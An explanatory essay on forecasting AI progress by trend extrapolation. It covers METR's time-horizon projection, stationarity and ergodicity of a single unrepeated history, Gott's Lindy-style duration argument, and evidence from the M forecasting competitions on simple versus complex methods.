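# Forecasting AI progress from a single, unrepeated history

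## What is being forecast, and from what record?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, or how much computing power and money its developers will use along the way. Much of their work is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a pattern to past values of something measurable and continuing it into the future. Demographers do this with population, and the chip industry did it for half a century with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles at a steady rate. AI forecasters have less to work with, because the record of AI development is short and comes from a single history that nobody can rerun to see how else it might have gone.

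### A forecast in three parts

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published the field's best-known extrapolation in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) projected that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. The projection uses a series of measurements, a line fitted to them and a threshold.

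The series consists of time horizons. METR timed skilled people on most of a suite of about 170 tasks, largely in software engineering and machine learning, and then tested about a dozen AI models, dating from 2019 to early 2025, on the same suite. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available, had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

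The line runs through the logarithms of these horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. Its slope corresponds to the horizon doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR chose exponential growth over other shapes because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, linear and hyperbolic curves both fitted the 2019–2025 data much worse.

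The threshold is a month of human work, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours. They chose it partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as a new hire does. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. If the horizon doubles every 218 days (slightly longer than the headline figure), it reaches a month after 4.8 years, in the autumn of 2029. A fuller calculation, which varied the tasks, models and statistical settings, gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

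The forecast depends mostly on the growth rate, and on that rate staying where it is. If every horizon were really half of what METR measured, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. The interval of late 2028 to early 2031 assumes that the trend continues. It leaves out future changes in the growth rate and the question of whether results on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work, and Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to those two things. A sensible person should therefore consider a considerably wider range of dates.

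The threshold needs its own argument. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares this sort of forecasting to watching water heat up. Water doesn't bubble at 150° Fahrenheit, but someone who sees the temperature rising and knows that water boils at 212° can predict that it will. We know the boiling point from physics, but the 167-hour threshold is a judgement. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and clear instructions, and involve no colleagues, so a model could reach 167 hours on them and still fail at a month of somebody's actual job.

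### Three kinds of series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters usually follow it from about 2010, which gives them some sixteen years of data. Some cost series cover what developers spend to train a model, with estimates going back roughly a decade. Others cover what customers pay to use one, starting in 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to its language model GPT-3. Benchmark scores measure how well models do on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a single benchmark rarely stays informative for more than a few years.

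Compute is the longest of these records and looks the most regular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, estimates that compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. Many of the individual values are outsiders' estimates, though, because developers often keep the true figures private. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed only in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

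Benchmarks have a different problem, which is that they stop showing progress once models answer most of the questions correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach, so the test had little room left to show further progress. Researchers address this by combining tests. METR's time horizon combines tasks of very different lengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single capability score from many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyzes the trend in about four years of these scores.

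A benchmark point, unlike a dollar or an arithmetic operation, is not a fixed amount of anything. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter.

### The vocabulary, on five numbers

An invented series makes the statistical terms easier to grasp. Suppose that someone scores the best AI system once a year and gets these results:

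| Year | Score | Doublings since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | 8 | 3 |
| 2024 | 32 | 5 |

On an ordinary chart, the 32 dwarfs the earlier values. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 4 to 8. The right-hand column of the table does the same by counting doublings. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this scale. Its steepness is easiest to express as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a given rate, which was one year between 2020 and 2023. Real AI data need a logarithmic scale because they cover such a wide range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons from METR's chart that run from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,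 which is 1,440 times as long.

The drift is the average change per period, usually on a logarithmic scale. Over its full four years, the invented series doubles five times, so its drift is 1.25 doublings a year.

In 2024 the score rose by two doublings when one would have been normal. What to expect for 2025 depends on what sort of process produced that surprise. Write *y* for the logarithm of the score, *b* for the drift and *e* for a random shock. One candidate is a deterministic trend, a fixed line to which the series returns after each shock:

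*y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *e*ₜ

Here the shock affects only its own year. If the line rises by one doubling a year from its starting point in 2020, the forecast for 2025 is 32, the same as the 2024 score, because 2024 was merely a lucky year. The other candidate is a random walk with drift, in which each value is the last one plus the drift plus a new shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b* + *e*ₜ

Under the random walk, the 2024 gain is permanent. With the same drift of one doubling a year, the forecast for 2025 is 64, and every later forecast is also twice what the fixed line gives. The random walk therefore reaches a threshold of 1,024, ten doublings above the start, in 2029, while the fixed line reaches it in 2030. If the forecaster estimates the drift from all five values, it is 1.25 doublings a year, and the random walk reaches the threshold in 2028. Five observations are far too few to show which of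 these forecasts is right.

The usual way to choose a forecasting method is to compare it with a naive baseline, a simple forecast that it must beat to be worth using. For 2025, the no-change baseline is 32, and the growth baseline, which extends the last value at the past average growth rate, is about 76. A hindcast, or backtest, can test whether a method does better by forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. At the end of 2023, the growth baseline would have given 16 for 2024, and the no-change baseline 8. The actual score was 32, so the growth baseline was too low by one doubling and the no-change baseline by two.

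The two processes differ most in their prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Suppose the yearly shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Around a fixed line whose position is known, an 80% interval extends 0.64 doublings either way, a factor of about 1.6, whether the forecast is one year ahead or nine. In the random walk, the shocks accumulate, so the interval's width grows with the square root of the number of years. At nine years it is three times as wide as at one year, 1.9 doublings either way, or a factor of nearly four. In practice, forecasters always have to estimate the slope too, which widens both intervals.

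METR's projection combines elements of a deterministic trend and a random walk. The regression fits a deterministic trend to the history, while the calculation from o1's 39 minutes adds drift to a single model's value, as a random-walk forecast would. Both methods gave a central date in the second half of 2029, so the choice between them hardly affected that date. The choice matters more for the interval, which Kwa and colleagues obtained by perturbing past data, without accumulating future shocks.

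### One history, and changing conditions

A weather forecaster has thousands of comparable days on which to check a method. If rain fell on about 70% of the days to which the method gave a 70% chance, the forecaster has good reason to trust its next 70% forecast. Karnofsky draws a similar contrast with election forecasting, which has hundreds of polls and a record of how well polls predicted earlier elections. He had no set of similar past forecasts for advanced AI. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed the lack of resolved forecasts, those whose outcomes are known, among the field's main weaknesses.

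Statisticians call a record like AI's one realisation of a process, meaning one of the many paths the process could have produced. Adding models to the chart does not add realisations, because models released in the same years share chips, research ideas and, often, investors. Hindcasts from 2021 and 2023 therefore test a method twice on much the same chance events.

The process has also been changing. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR reported another change in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian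 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. A lasting change like this in the process that produces a data series is called a structural break. If AI now does a real share of AI research, data from the years when people did nearly all of it may be a poor guide to the next few years.

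Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can also influence their own outcome. Government officials use them to set policy, investors to allocate capital, and laboratory leaders to plan research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart, AI companies competing for the highest time horizon, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. The trend may have persisted partly because people believed in it and invested in continuing it.

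The two broad alternatives to extrapolation are modelling the causes of progress and asking experts. The most influential causal model, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, used the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how much compute a comparable AI would need, and projected when that much would be available. Its median date was around 2050. Researchers collect expert judgement through surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. Both approaches can use information that a fitted line leaves out, such as a coming shortage of chips or a promising new training method. But they still draw on the same single history, because causal models take their growth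 rates for compute and efficiency from the existing series, and the experts formed their views while watching the same trends.

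## What can one unrepeated history tell us about its future?

Ideally, we would measure how fast AI tends to develop by running its history a thousand times from the same start and averaging the growth across the runs. Statisticians call such a collection of runs an ensemble. *Time vs. Ensemble Averages for Nonstationary Time Series* (2008) points out that economists lack one too, because they have a single historical series and can't repeat the experiment as a physicist could. They can instead average over time, treating ten years of one history as a substitute for ten histories. This works only if the process is stationary and ergodic.

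### When years can replace reruns

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. For example, any run of three consecutive values has the same distribution whether it starts in 2015 or 2025. Training compute and time horizons are not stationary, because they keep rising. But trend extrapolation only needs the yearly *changes* in their logarithms to be stationary. A random walk with drift meets this condition, because each year's change comes from the same distribution as the last.

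A stationary process is ergodic if the average over one long run converges to the average over the whole ensemble of possible histories. AI progress would not be ergodic if, for example, an early accident had permanently set its growth at either one or two doublings a year, with equal probability. The yearly changes within each history would be stationary, and their average would settle near either one or two. The ensemble average would be 1.5, but nobody could discover that from a single history.

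This matters less for forecasting than one might expect. As *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) explains, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, and each history comes from just one of them. Forecasters in the two-doubling history need the figure of two, and the 1.5 would only mislead them. So we can in principle learn from a single history how it will continue, even though we cannot learn from it how likely rapid AI progress was to begin with.

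Even where one history is enough in principle, the record must be very long. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) uses the term "quasi-non-ergodic" for processes whose averages converge but take longer than a human lifespan to do so. How far ahead the forecast looks also matters. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) proves that someone watching one stationary history will eventually predict the next period well most of the time, but that no amount of data guarantees the same for long-run events. Forecasts about the 2030s from a record that began around 2010 or 2019 are closer to the long-run case.

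In AI, stationarity is doubtful. Spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, so one source of the yearly gains must eventually slow. If AI systems take over more of the research, each year's gain will depend on how capable they already are, so the distribution of gains will shift as capability rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) weighs this against the tendency of research fields to need more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress, and leaves open which effect will be stronger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends its combined capability score at 0.55 units a year, a gain of 1.65 units in three years, but warns that this "naive" forecast could be wrong if the drivers of progress change. The accelerations that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 and METR to October 2025 suggest that such changes have already happened.

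### The drift depends on the length of the record

Suppose, generously, that none of this is a problem and that the logarithm of AI capability really is a random walk with constant drift *b*. The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change. Writing out that average for a record of *T* years, every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

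*b̂* = [(*y*₁ − *y*₀) + (*y*₂ − *y*₁) + … + (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁)] / *T* = (*y*ₜ − *y*₀) / *T*, where *t* = *T*

Only the first and last points remain. The distance between them is *bT* plus the sum of all the shocks, so the estimate differs from the true drift by that sum divided by *T*. If the shocks are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of σ√*T*. Dividing by *T* gives the standard error, the typical size of the mistake:

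standard error of *b̂* = σ/√*T*

If yearly noise is 0.6 doublings, a growth rate estimated from a five-year record has a standard error of 0.6/√5, or about 0.27 doublings a year. If the record shows METR's seven-month doubling time, which is 1.7 doublings a year, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.2 doublings a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months. The eight doublings between o1's time horizon and a month of work would then take between 3.6 and 6.7 years, before allowing for future shocks.

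Fifty models released over five years give no better estimate of average growth than five models over the same period. With ten models a year, each step covers a tenth of a year and brings a smaller shock, but the fifty small shocks add up to the same total as the five large ones. Robert Merton made this point about share prices in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980). Checking prices daily instead of yearly makes the estimate of their volatility about nineteen times as precise but does not improve the estimate of their average growth. Extra AI models likewise improve the estimate of σ. They also average out errors in measuring individual models, which matters if the first or last point is a bad measurement.

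An ordinary regression can hide the problem, because its usual standard error assumes that each point's distance from the line is independent of the others. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) measured the effect of this assumption in data on how cities' incomes vary with their size. Over 51 years, assuming independence made the standard error too small by a factor of 6.4. A random-walk calculation came within 10% of the observed error for all periods of 35 years or more.

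AI's drift is large compared with its noise, which gives AI forecasters one advantage over investors. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) gives a formula for how long a record must be to detect a drift reliably. For a stock market whose average excess return is a third of its yearly volatility, the formula gives about 72 years. For AI, with 1.7 doublings a year and noise of 0.6, it gives about one year. A short record is therefore enough to establish that AI is improving, but distinguishing a seven-month doubling time from a ten-month one takes nearly eleven years by the same standard. That difference moves METR's date by two years.

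### Too few breaks to count

Waiting for a longer record reduces the error slowly, because halving it from 0.27 takes four times as much history. Twenty years of AI data also include years before neural networks with many layers, the basis of today's systems, dominated the field. Those older data make the drift estimate more precise only if the drift was the same then.

A single history gives little evidence of how often the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found one break in about four years of capability scores. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, one in four years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one break every 160 years to one every nine months. The chance of at least one more in the next five years could therefore be anywhere from 3% to almost 100%. A second break in the same four years would narrow the range only to between one every 17 years and one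 every seven months. The size of breaks is even harder to estimate, because one or two examples give almost no idea how large the next could be, or whether it will be a speed-up or a slowdown.

A smooth record is therefore weak evidence that the future will be smooth. Leaving breaks in the trend out of a prediction interval, as METR does, amounts to assuming that none will happen.

### Substitutes for repetition

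When a series is too short to show how often its trend breaks, forecasters can look at other series. For example, researchers have pooled the cost records of 53 technologies to see how far trend forecasts typically miss. If AI is typical of the group, these errors show how reliable the same method is likely to be for AI. The pool can't be used to estimate AI's drift, because every technology has its own.

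Separate trend lines, such as compute growth, benchmark saturation and time horizons, can corroborate one another, as Sarma and colleagues argue, but they are far from independent. Compute growth is one cause of better scores, and the same few models set the records on most tests. Pooling dozens of AI benchmarks therefore reduces error less than pooling independent ones would. The statistician Philip Dawid shows in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that when measurements are equally correlated, part of the error in their average remains however many there are. If the errors of individual benchmark trends have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten benchmarks cuts the standard error by about 9%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by less than 11%.

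*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast capability milestones from the public record. The software worked, but the analysis needed strong assumptions that the data could not support. Too few models had results on several measures, the links between benchmarks were uncertain, and much of the evidence came from a few sources.

Developers make poor replicates too, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all draw on the same research ideas. When reasoning models succeeded, the whole industry adopted them. That was one event, and counting it once per company would misrepresent how often such changes happen.

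Controlled experiments, unlike history, can be repeated. A laboratory can train many small models, change only the amount of compute or data, and repeat any run. This is how researchers established scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's resources and its performance. Such experiments can show what more compute would achieve with a given method, but forecasts of whether anyone will pay for the compute, or when someone will invent a better method, still have to rely on the single history.

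### Scoring forecasts on one sequence

Because history can't be rerun, Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed testing the forecasts rather than the process that generates the data. He called this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". A forecasting system forecasts the next value using only the data so far. When the value arrives, the statistician scores the forecast, the system updates, and the cycle repeats. The verdict must depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes, a requirement that Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), call the weak prequential principle. One history is therefore enough to run the test, since how the system would have done in another history is irrelevant.

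There are several ways to score the lists. A simple one is to check calibration, which means checking whether the average forecast probability approaches the actual frequency of the event. Another is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, never risking debt. If the forecasts are good, the gambler should not be able to get rich.

Suppose an AI forecaster issues an 80% prediction interval each year for five years. A gambler starts with £1 and each year bets three-eighths of his money, at odds of four to one, that the value will fall outside the interval. A miss by the forecaster multiplies his capital by 2.5, and a hit multiplies it by 0.625. If three of the five values fall outside their intervals, when only one would be expected, he finishes with £6.10. Dawid and Vovk measure the mismatch between forecasts and outcomes as one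 divided by the gambler's highest capital, so he would need £20 at some point to reach the conventional 5% level of significance. His capital never reaches £20, whatever order the misses come in, so five annual forecasts are too few to discredit even a forecaster this bad.

Dawid's slides assume "reasonably extensive data", and AI forecasting has little. The rule that each forecast must come before its outcome is also hard to follow. In a hindcast, the curve is fitted only to data up to 2021, but the person who chose an exponential curve over a straight line may have seen the data up to 2025. Short-range forecasts are also easier to test than long-range ones. Six years of data allow dozens of monthly forecasts but only one five-year forecast that does not overlap with another, and the claims people care about, such as METR's date for a one-month time horizon, are about events roughly five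 years away. Even a method that passes every one-step test can fail to predict the next break in the trend.

### The argument from duration alone

A different approach ignores the shape of the trend and uses only its age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumed that we do not observe things at special moments. Then the fraction of a thing's total lifespan that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The future is at least *Y* times as long as the past exactly when that fraction is no more than 1/(1 + *Y*), so:

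P(future ≥ *Y* × past) = 1/(1 + *Y*)

Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

Scott Alexander applied the idea to AI in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He called it Lindy's Law, a common name for the claim that the longer something has lasted, the longer it should continue. People usually date the present era of AI, in which developers improve models largely by making them bigger, from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. For two more years *Y* is 2/7, so the chance that the trend lasts at least that long is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander offered this only as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress, and he wondered what such a distribution could mean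 for AI.

The 22% figure depends on which average is meant. Alexander also wrote that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. Under Gott's formula, that is true of the median, but the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a version of Lindy's law in which the mean remaining life equals the present age. Under that version, the chance of surviving from year seven to year nine is (7/9)², so the chance of ending within two years is about 40%.

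The start date matters as much. Alexander mentioned 2017 as an alternative, his date for OpenAI's early language model GPT-1. Other choices are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, start of the usual compute series | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, usual start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
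| April 2024, faster growth in the ECI | 2 years | 50% |

Each row describes a different trend, and the formula does not help to choose between them. It also does not predict what happens after a trend ends. The trend that ended in April 2024 was followed by faster growth, so even if the 22% were correct, it would not be the probability of a slowdown.

### Which cases count as similar?

The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome differs from group to group. AI progress since 2019 is a trend in computing, like Moore's law, which lasted half a century. It is also a boom in AI research, and earlier booms ended in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and the late 1980s. Alexander himself cited the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

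The group we place a trend in determines what we can infer from its age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts two patterns of survival. Under a power law, which Gott's rule assumes, the chance of surviving another year rises with age. Under memoryless decay, it stays the same. For things that wear out, it falls. For example, if trends like AI's never lasted more than ten years, and every length up to ten were equally common, a seven-year-old trend would have a 67% chance of ending within two years. With enough completed cases, a researcher could plot their lifespans to see which pattern fits, but there is no agreed list of such cases for AI.

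The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticised Gott's rule on these grounds. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. It also gives a dog of any age an even chance of reaching twice that age. Caves picked the six oldest dogs belonging to members of his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reported that Gott would have lost all six bets.

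If we know that something is in progress but not how old it is, Gott's formula is correct but useless. Once we know the age, as the dogs illustrate, the answer depends entirely on our prior beliefs about how long such things last. The age rules out shorter lifespans but leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. Gott's formula then follows only from a prior that gives a total duration *T* a weight proportional to 1/*T*², which Caves considered reasonable only where no natural time scale can be identified.

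Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that picking out the oldest dogs was unfair, because the rule applies to a dog chosen at random. He had also tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. His 95% interval for how much longer they would stay in power ran from 1/39 to 39 times their time in power so far, and it held for 94.55% of the decided cases. The test was a success, but the interval is very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from nine more weeks to 273 more years.

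Gott made an exception for weddings, since the guests are there because the marriage is beginning. AI may be a similar exception, because people started asking how long the trend would last once it had become dramatic, not at a random moment. AI also has identifiable time scales, including how long it takes to build data centers and power plants and how long investors will wait for a return. These are more relevant to spending than to new ideas, but they still mean that AI does not meet the conditions Caves set for the rule.

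### Does ignorance favour the trend?

Alexander argued that those who expect AI progress to level off should either produce a model of when and why it will, or accept the default that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He granted that all growth eventually meets a limit, but said people are bad at predicting when. His examples include United Nations forecasters, who kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters, who did the same with the growth of solar power.

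A plausible reason for such errors is that the limits of a known method are easy to see, while its replacement may not exist yet. An engineer can correctly predict that one way of improving chips or training data will run out and still be wrong about the trend, because another method takes over. Someone who extrapolates the trend without understanding what drives it avoids this mistake.

Sceptics answer that replacements can arrive late, leaving long flat stretches between one S-shaped curve and the next, and that the theory gives no way to predict how long these will last. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, but its growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, and the increase since then has been close to a straight line. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth from before the 2008 financial crisis would have been wrong for a decade. Alexander's examples are also all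 of people who predicted a levelling-off too early, so they cannot show how often people make the opposite mistake. A fair count would need a set of trends chosen without regard to how they ended.

Alexander is right that "all growth ends" is useless without a date. But "it will last another seven years" is also a claim about timing, and it needs evidence just as much as a predicted end date does. If we know nothing about the causes, a break could come at any time and in either direction. The recent growth rate is therefore a sensible central forecast for the next year or two, but the intervals around it should be much wider than those from a line fitted to a smooth record.

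## Have time-series methods beaten naive baselines?

Extending recent growth is close to the simplest way to forecast a growing series. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tested whether far more elaborate statistical methods forecast better, and for decades they usually found little or no improvement. Machine learning clearly beat the simple methods in 2020, but it had thousands of related series to learn from, which people forecasting AI progress don't have.

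### Two defeats in economics

In the 1960s, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania built a model of the US economy with more than a hundred equations. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared the model's forecasts with those of small models that used only each variable's own past values. For quarters after the fitting data ended, the small models had lower errors for most of the variables. The test covered only a couple of years, and the small models were not strictly naive, since Nelson chose and estimated one for each variable.

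In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange-rate models of the 1970s against a naive forecast of no change. The models explain a currency's value through money supplies, interest rates and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff used them to forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, from one month to a year ahead. The models failed to beat the no-change forecast, even though they were given the actual later values of money supplies and interest rates, which no real forecaster would have had.

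This result doesn't generalize to every series. Forecasting no change works well for an exchange rate, which has little drift compared with its monthly noise, but terribly for training compute, which grows several-fold a year.

### Four competitions

Forecasting competitions test many methods on many series. The best known are the M competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis, who started them. Contestants fit their methods to the early part of each series, and the organisers score the forecasts on the later part.

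For the first, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, ranging from single firms' figures to national output and population. They forecast six years ahead on yearly data, eight quarters on quarterly data and 18 months on monthly data. The Box-Jenkins approach, which Nelson had used to build his small models, was now one of the elaborate methods. An analyst studies each series, chooses a model from a large family (the ARIMA models) and checks what the model leaves unexplained. This took more than an hour per series, so the analysts covered only 111 of them. On those, its average rank was statistically indistinguishable from that of simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts that a series will stay at a weighted average of its past values, with the most weight on recent ones. Makridakis,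 Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) recount that simple models had already beaten ARIMA models in a 1979 study.

In the 1982 results, methods with a trend did clearly better than a flat forecast on yearly series. Holt's method, which smooths the growth rate as well as the level, ranked about one place higher than the flat forecast on average among 21 methods, nearly four times the difference needed for significance at the 1% level. On monthly series, where noise can exceed a single month's growth, the flat forecast ranked slightly higher. People often shorten the 1982 results to "simple methods win", which leaves out this difference between yearly and monthly series.

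M3, whose results came out in 2000, had 3,003 series and more entries from neural network researchers. According to University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organisers reached conclusions similar to those of the earlier rounds. The Theta method did best on the main percentage measure of error. Its inventors needed several pages of algebra to describe it, but Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, proved that its forecasts are the same as those of simple exponential smoothing with drift. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set out where the drift comes from. The forecaster fits a straight line to the whole series and uses half its slope. With *l* for the smoothed current level and *τ* for the slope of the line, the forecast for *h* periods ahead is:

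*ŷ* = *l* + *h* × *τ*/2

Castle and colleagues then tried an even simpler rule, which forecasts the last value plus half of the past average growth, with a small correction for the latest shock. On M3's 645 yearly series, its average error was 16.1%, compared with 16.7% for Theta and 16.0% for a version of Theta that works on logarithms. When they dropped the last observation from every series, the simple rule did better than Theta on logarithms, at 15.6% against 15.9%. The ranking of these two similar methods was unstable even across 645 series, so we cannot establish which of two such methods is better from a single series on AI progress.

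Green and Armstrong (2015) found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. They counted a method as simple if decision-makers could easily understand it, so their review covers much more than naive baselines.

At first, pure machine-learning methods did no better than statistical ones. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from M3, and the machine-learning methods did worse at every horizon. M4, held the same year, used 100,000 series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a benchmark that averaged simple statistical methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.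 The winner, a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, had an error close to 10% lower than the averaging benchmark's.

That gain is real, but modest compared with what a very simple rule can achieve. Across all of M4, adding half the past growth gave an error about 13% lower than forecasting no change. This matches the score of the much more complicated method that Castle and colleagues had entered in the competition, though they devised the simple rule afterwards, with hindsight. On the daily series, which are largely financial, they found that a forecast of no change was very hard to beat.

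*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart's unit sales. The 42,840 series ranged from sales of one product in one store to total sales. Fewer than half of the teams (48.4%) beat a forecast of no change, and only 7.5% beat the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Anyone could enter online and most teams submitted a single forecast, so these percentages partly measure how casual entrants fare. But the winner, an undergraduate, had an error 22.4% below the benchmark's, and each of the top 50 teams beat that benchmark by more than 14%.

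Most of the leading teams whose methods are known used LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A single model could learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a weekend or a price cut, while exponential smoothing used only each product's own history. The teams also had data on prices, holidays and the days when shoppers could use food benefits. Adding only information on promotions and events made one exponential smoothing benchmark about 6% more accurate. The winner built 220 models and averaged the forecasts of six for each series. The top 50 teams' average gain was 40% on total sales but only about 3% on individual products, whose sales vary mostly by chance.

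### Why extra machinery can cost accuracy

Theoretical statisticians objected furiously to the early results, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos recall in their 2018 paper. Exponential smoothing is a special case of the ARIMA family, so they argued that it could not forecast better than the family as a whole. That would be true if forecasters knew the right model and its parameters, but they have to choose and estimate these from a short, noisy record.

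One danger is overfitting, which means mistaking noise for pattern. The invented scores used above for 2020 to 2024 were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable parameters, can fit the logarithms of all five scores exactly, but extending it gives 1,024 for 2025 and about two million for 2026. The random walk with a drift of one doubling a year misses some of the past scores but gives a sensible 64 for 2025.

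Testing on held-out data reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, because people can also overfit to the test data. M5 teams could check their entries against a hidden month of sales before choosing a final one. If every team had chosen the entry that later proved best, 12.2% would have beaten the top benchmark instead of 7.5%. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the difference to misleading validation scores. The forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin, quoted in SAS's *High on complexity* (2011), advises waiting before adopting a method that has been tested on very few observations.

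Errors in the estimated parameters do damage even when the model has the right form. Suppose that a series is a random walk with true drift *b* and yearly noise *σ*. A forecaster estimates the drift from *T* years of data and multiplies the estimate by a factor *k* before using it, so that *k* = 1 means trusting the estimate fully and *k* = 0 means forecasting no change. The expected squared error in the drift is:

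(1 − *k*)²*b*² + *k*²*σ*²/*T*

The first term is the cost of ignoring real growth and the second is the cost of trusting a noisy estimate. Their sum is smallest when:

*k* = *b*² / (*b*² + *σ*²/*T*)

Castle and colleagues found that 15 years of growth averaging 2.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, roughly reproduces the errors of no-change forecasts on M4's yearly data. Those figures give a *k* of 0.48, so halving the growth, as Theta does, is about right for a typical business or economic series. For five years of AI data with 1.7 doublings a year and noise of 0.6, *k* is 0.98, so estimation error gives almost no reason to lower the estimate of AI's growth rate. Someone who expects a slowdown needs another reason, such as a limit on chips or money.

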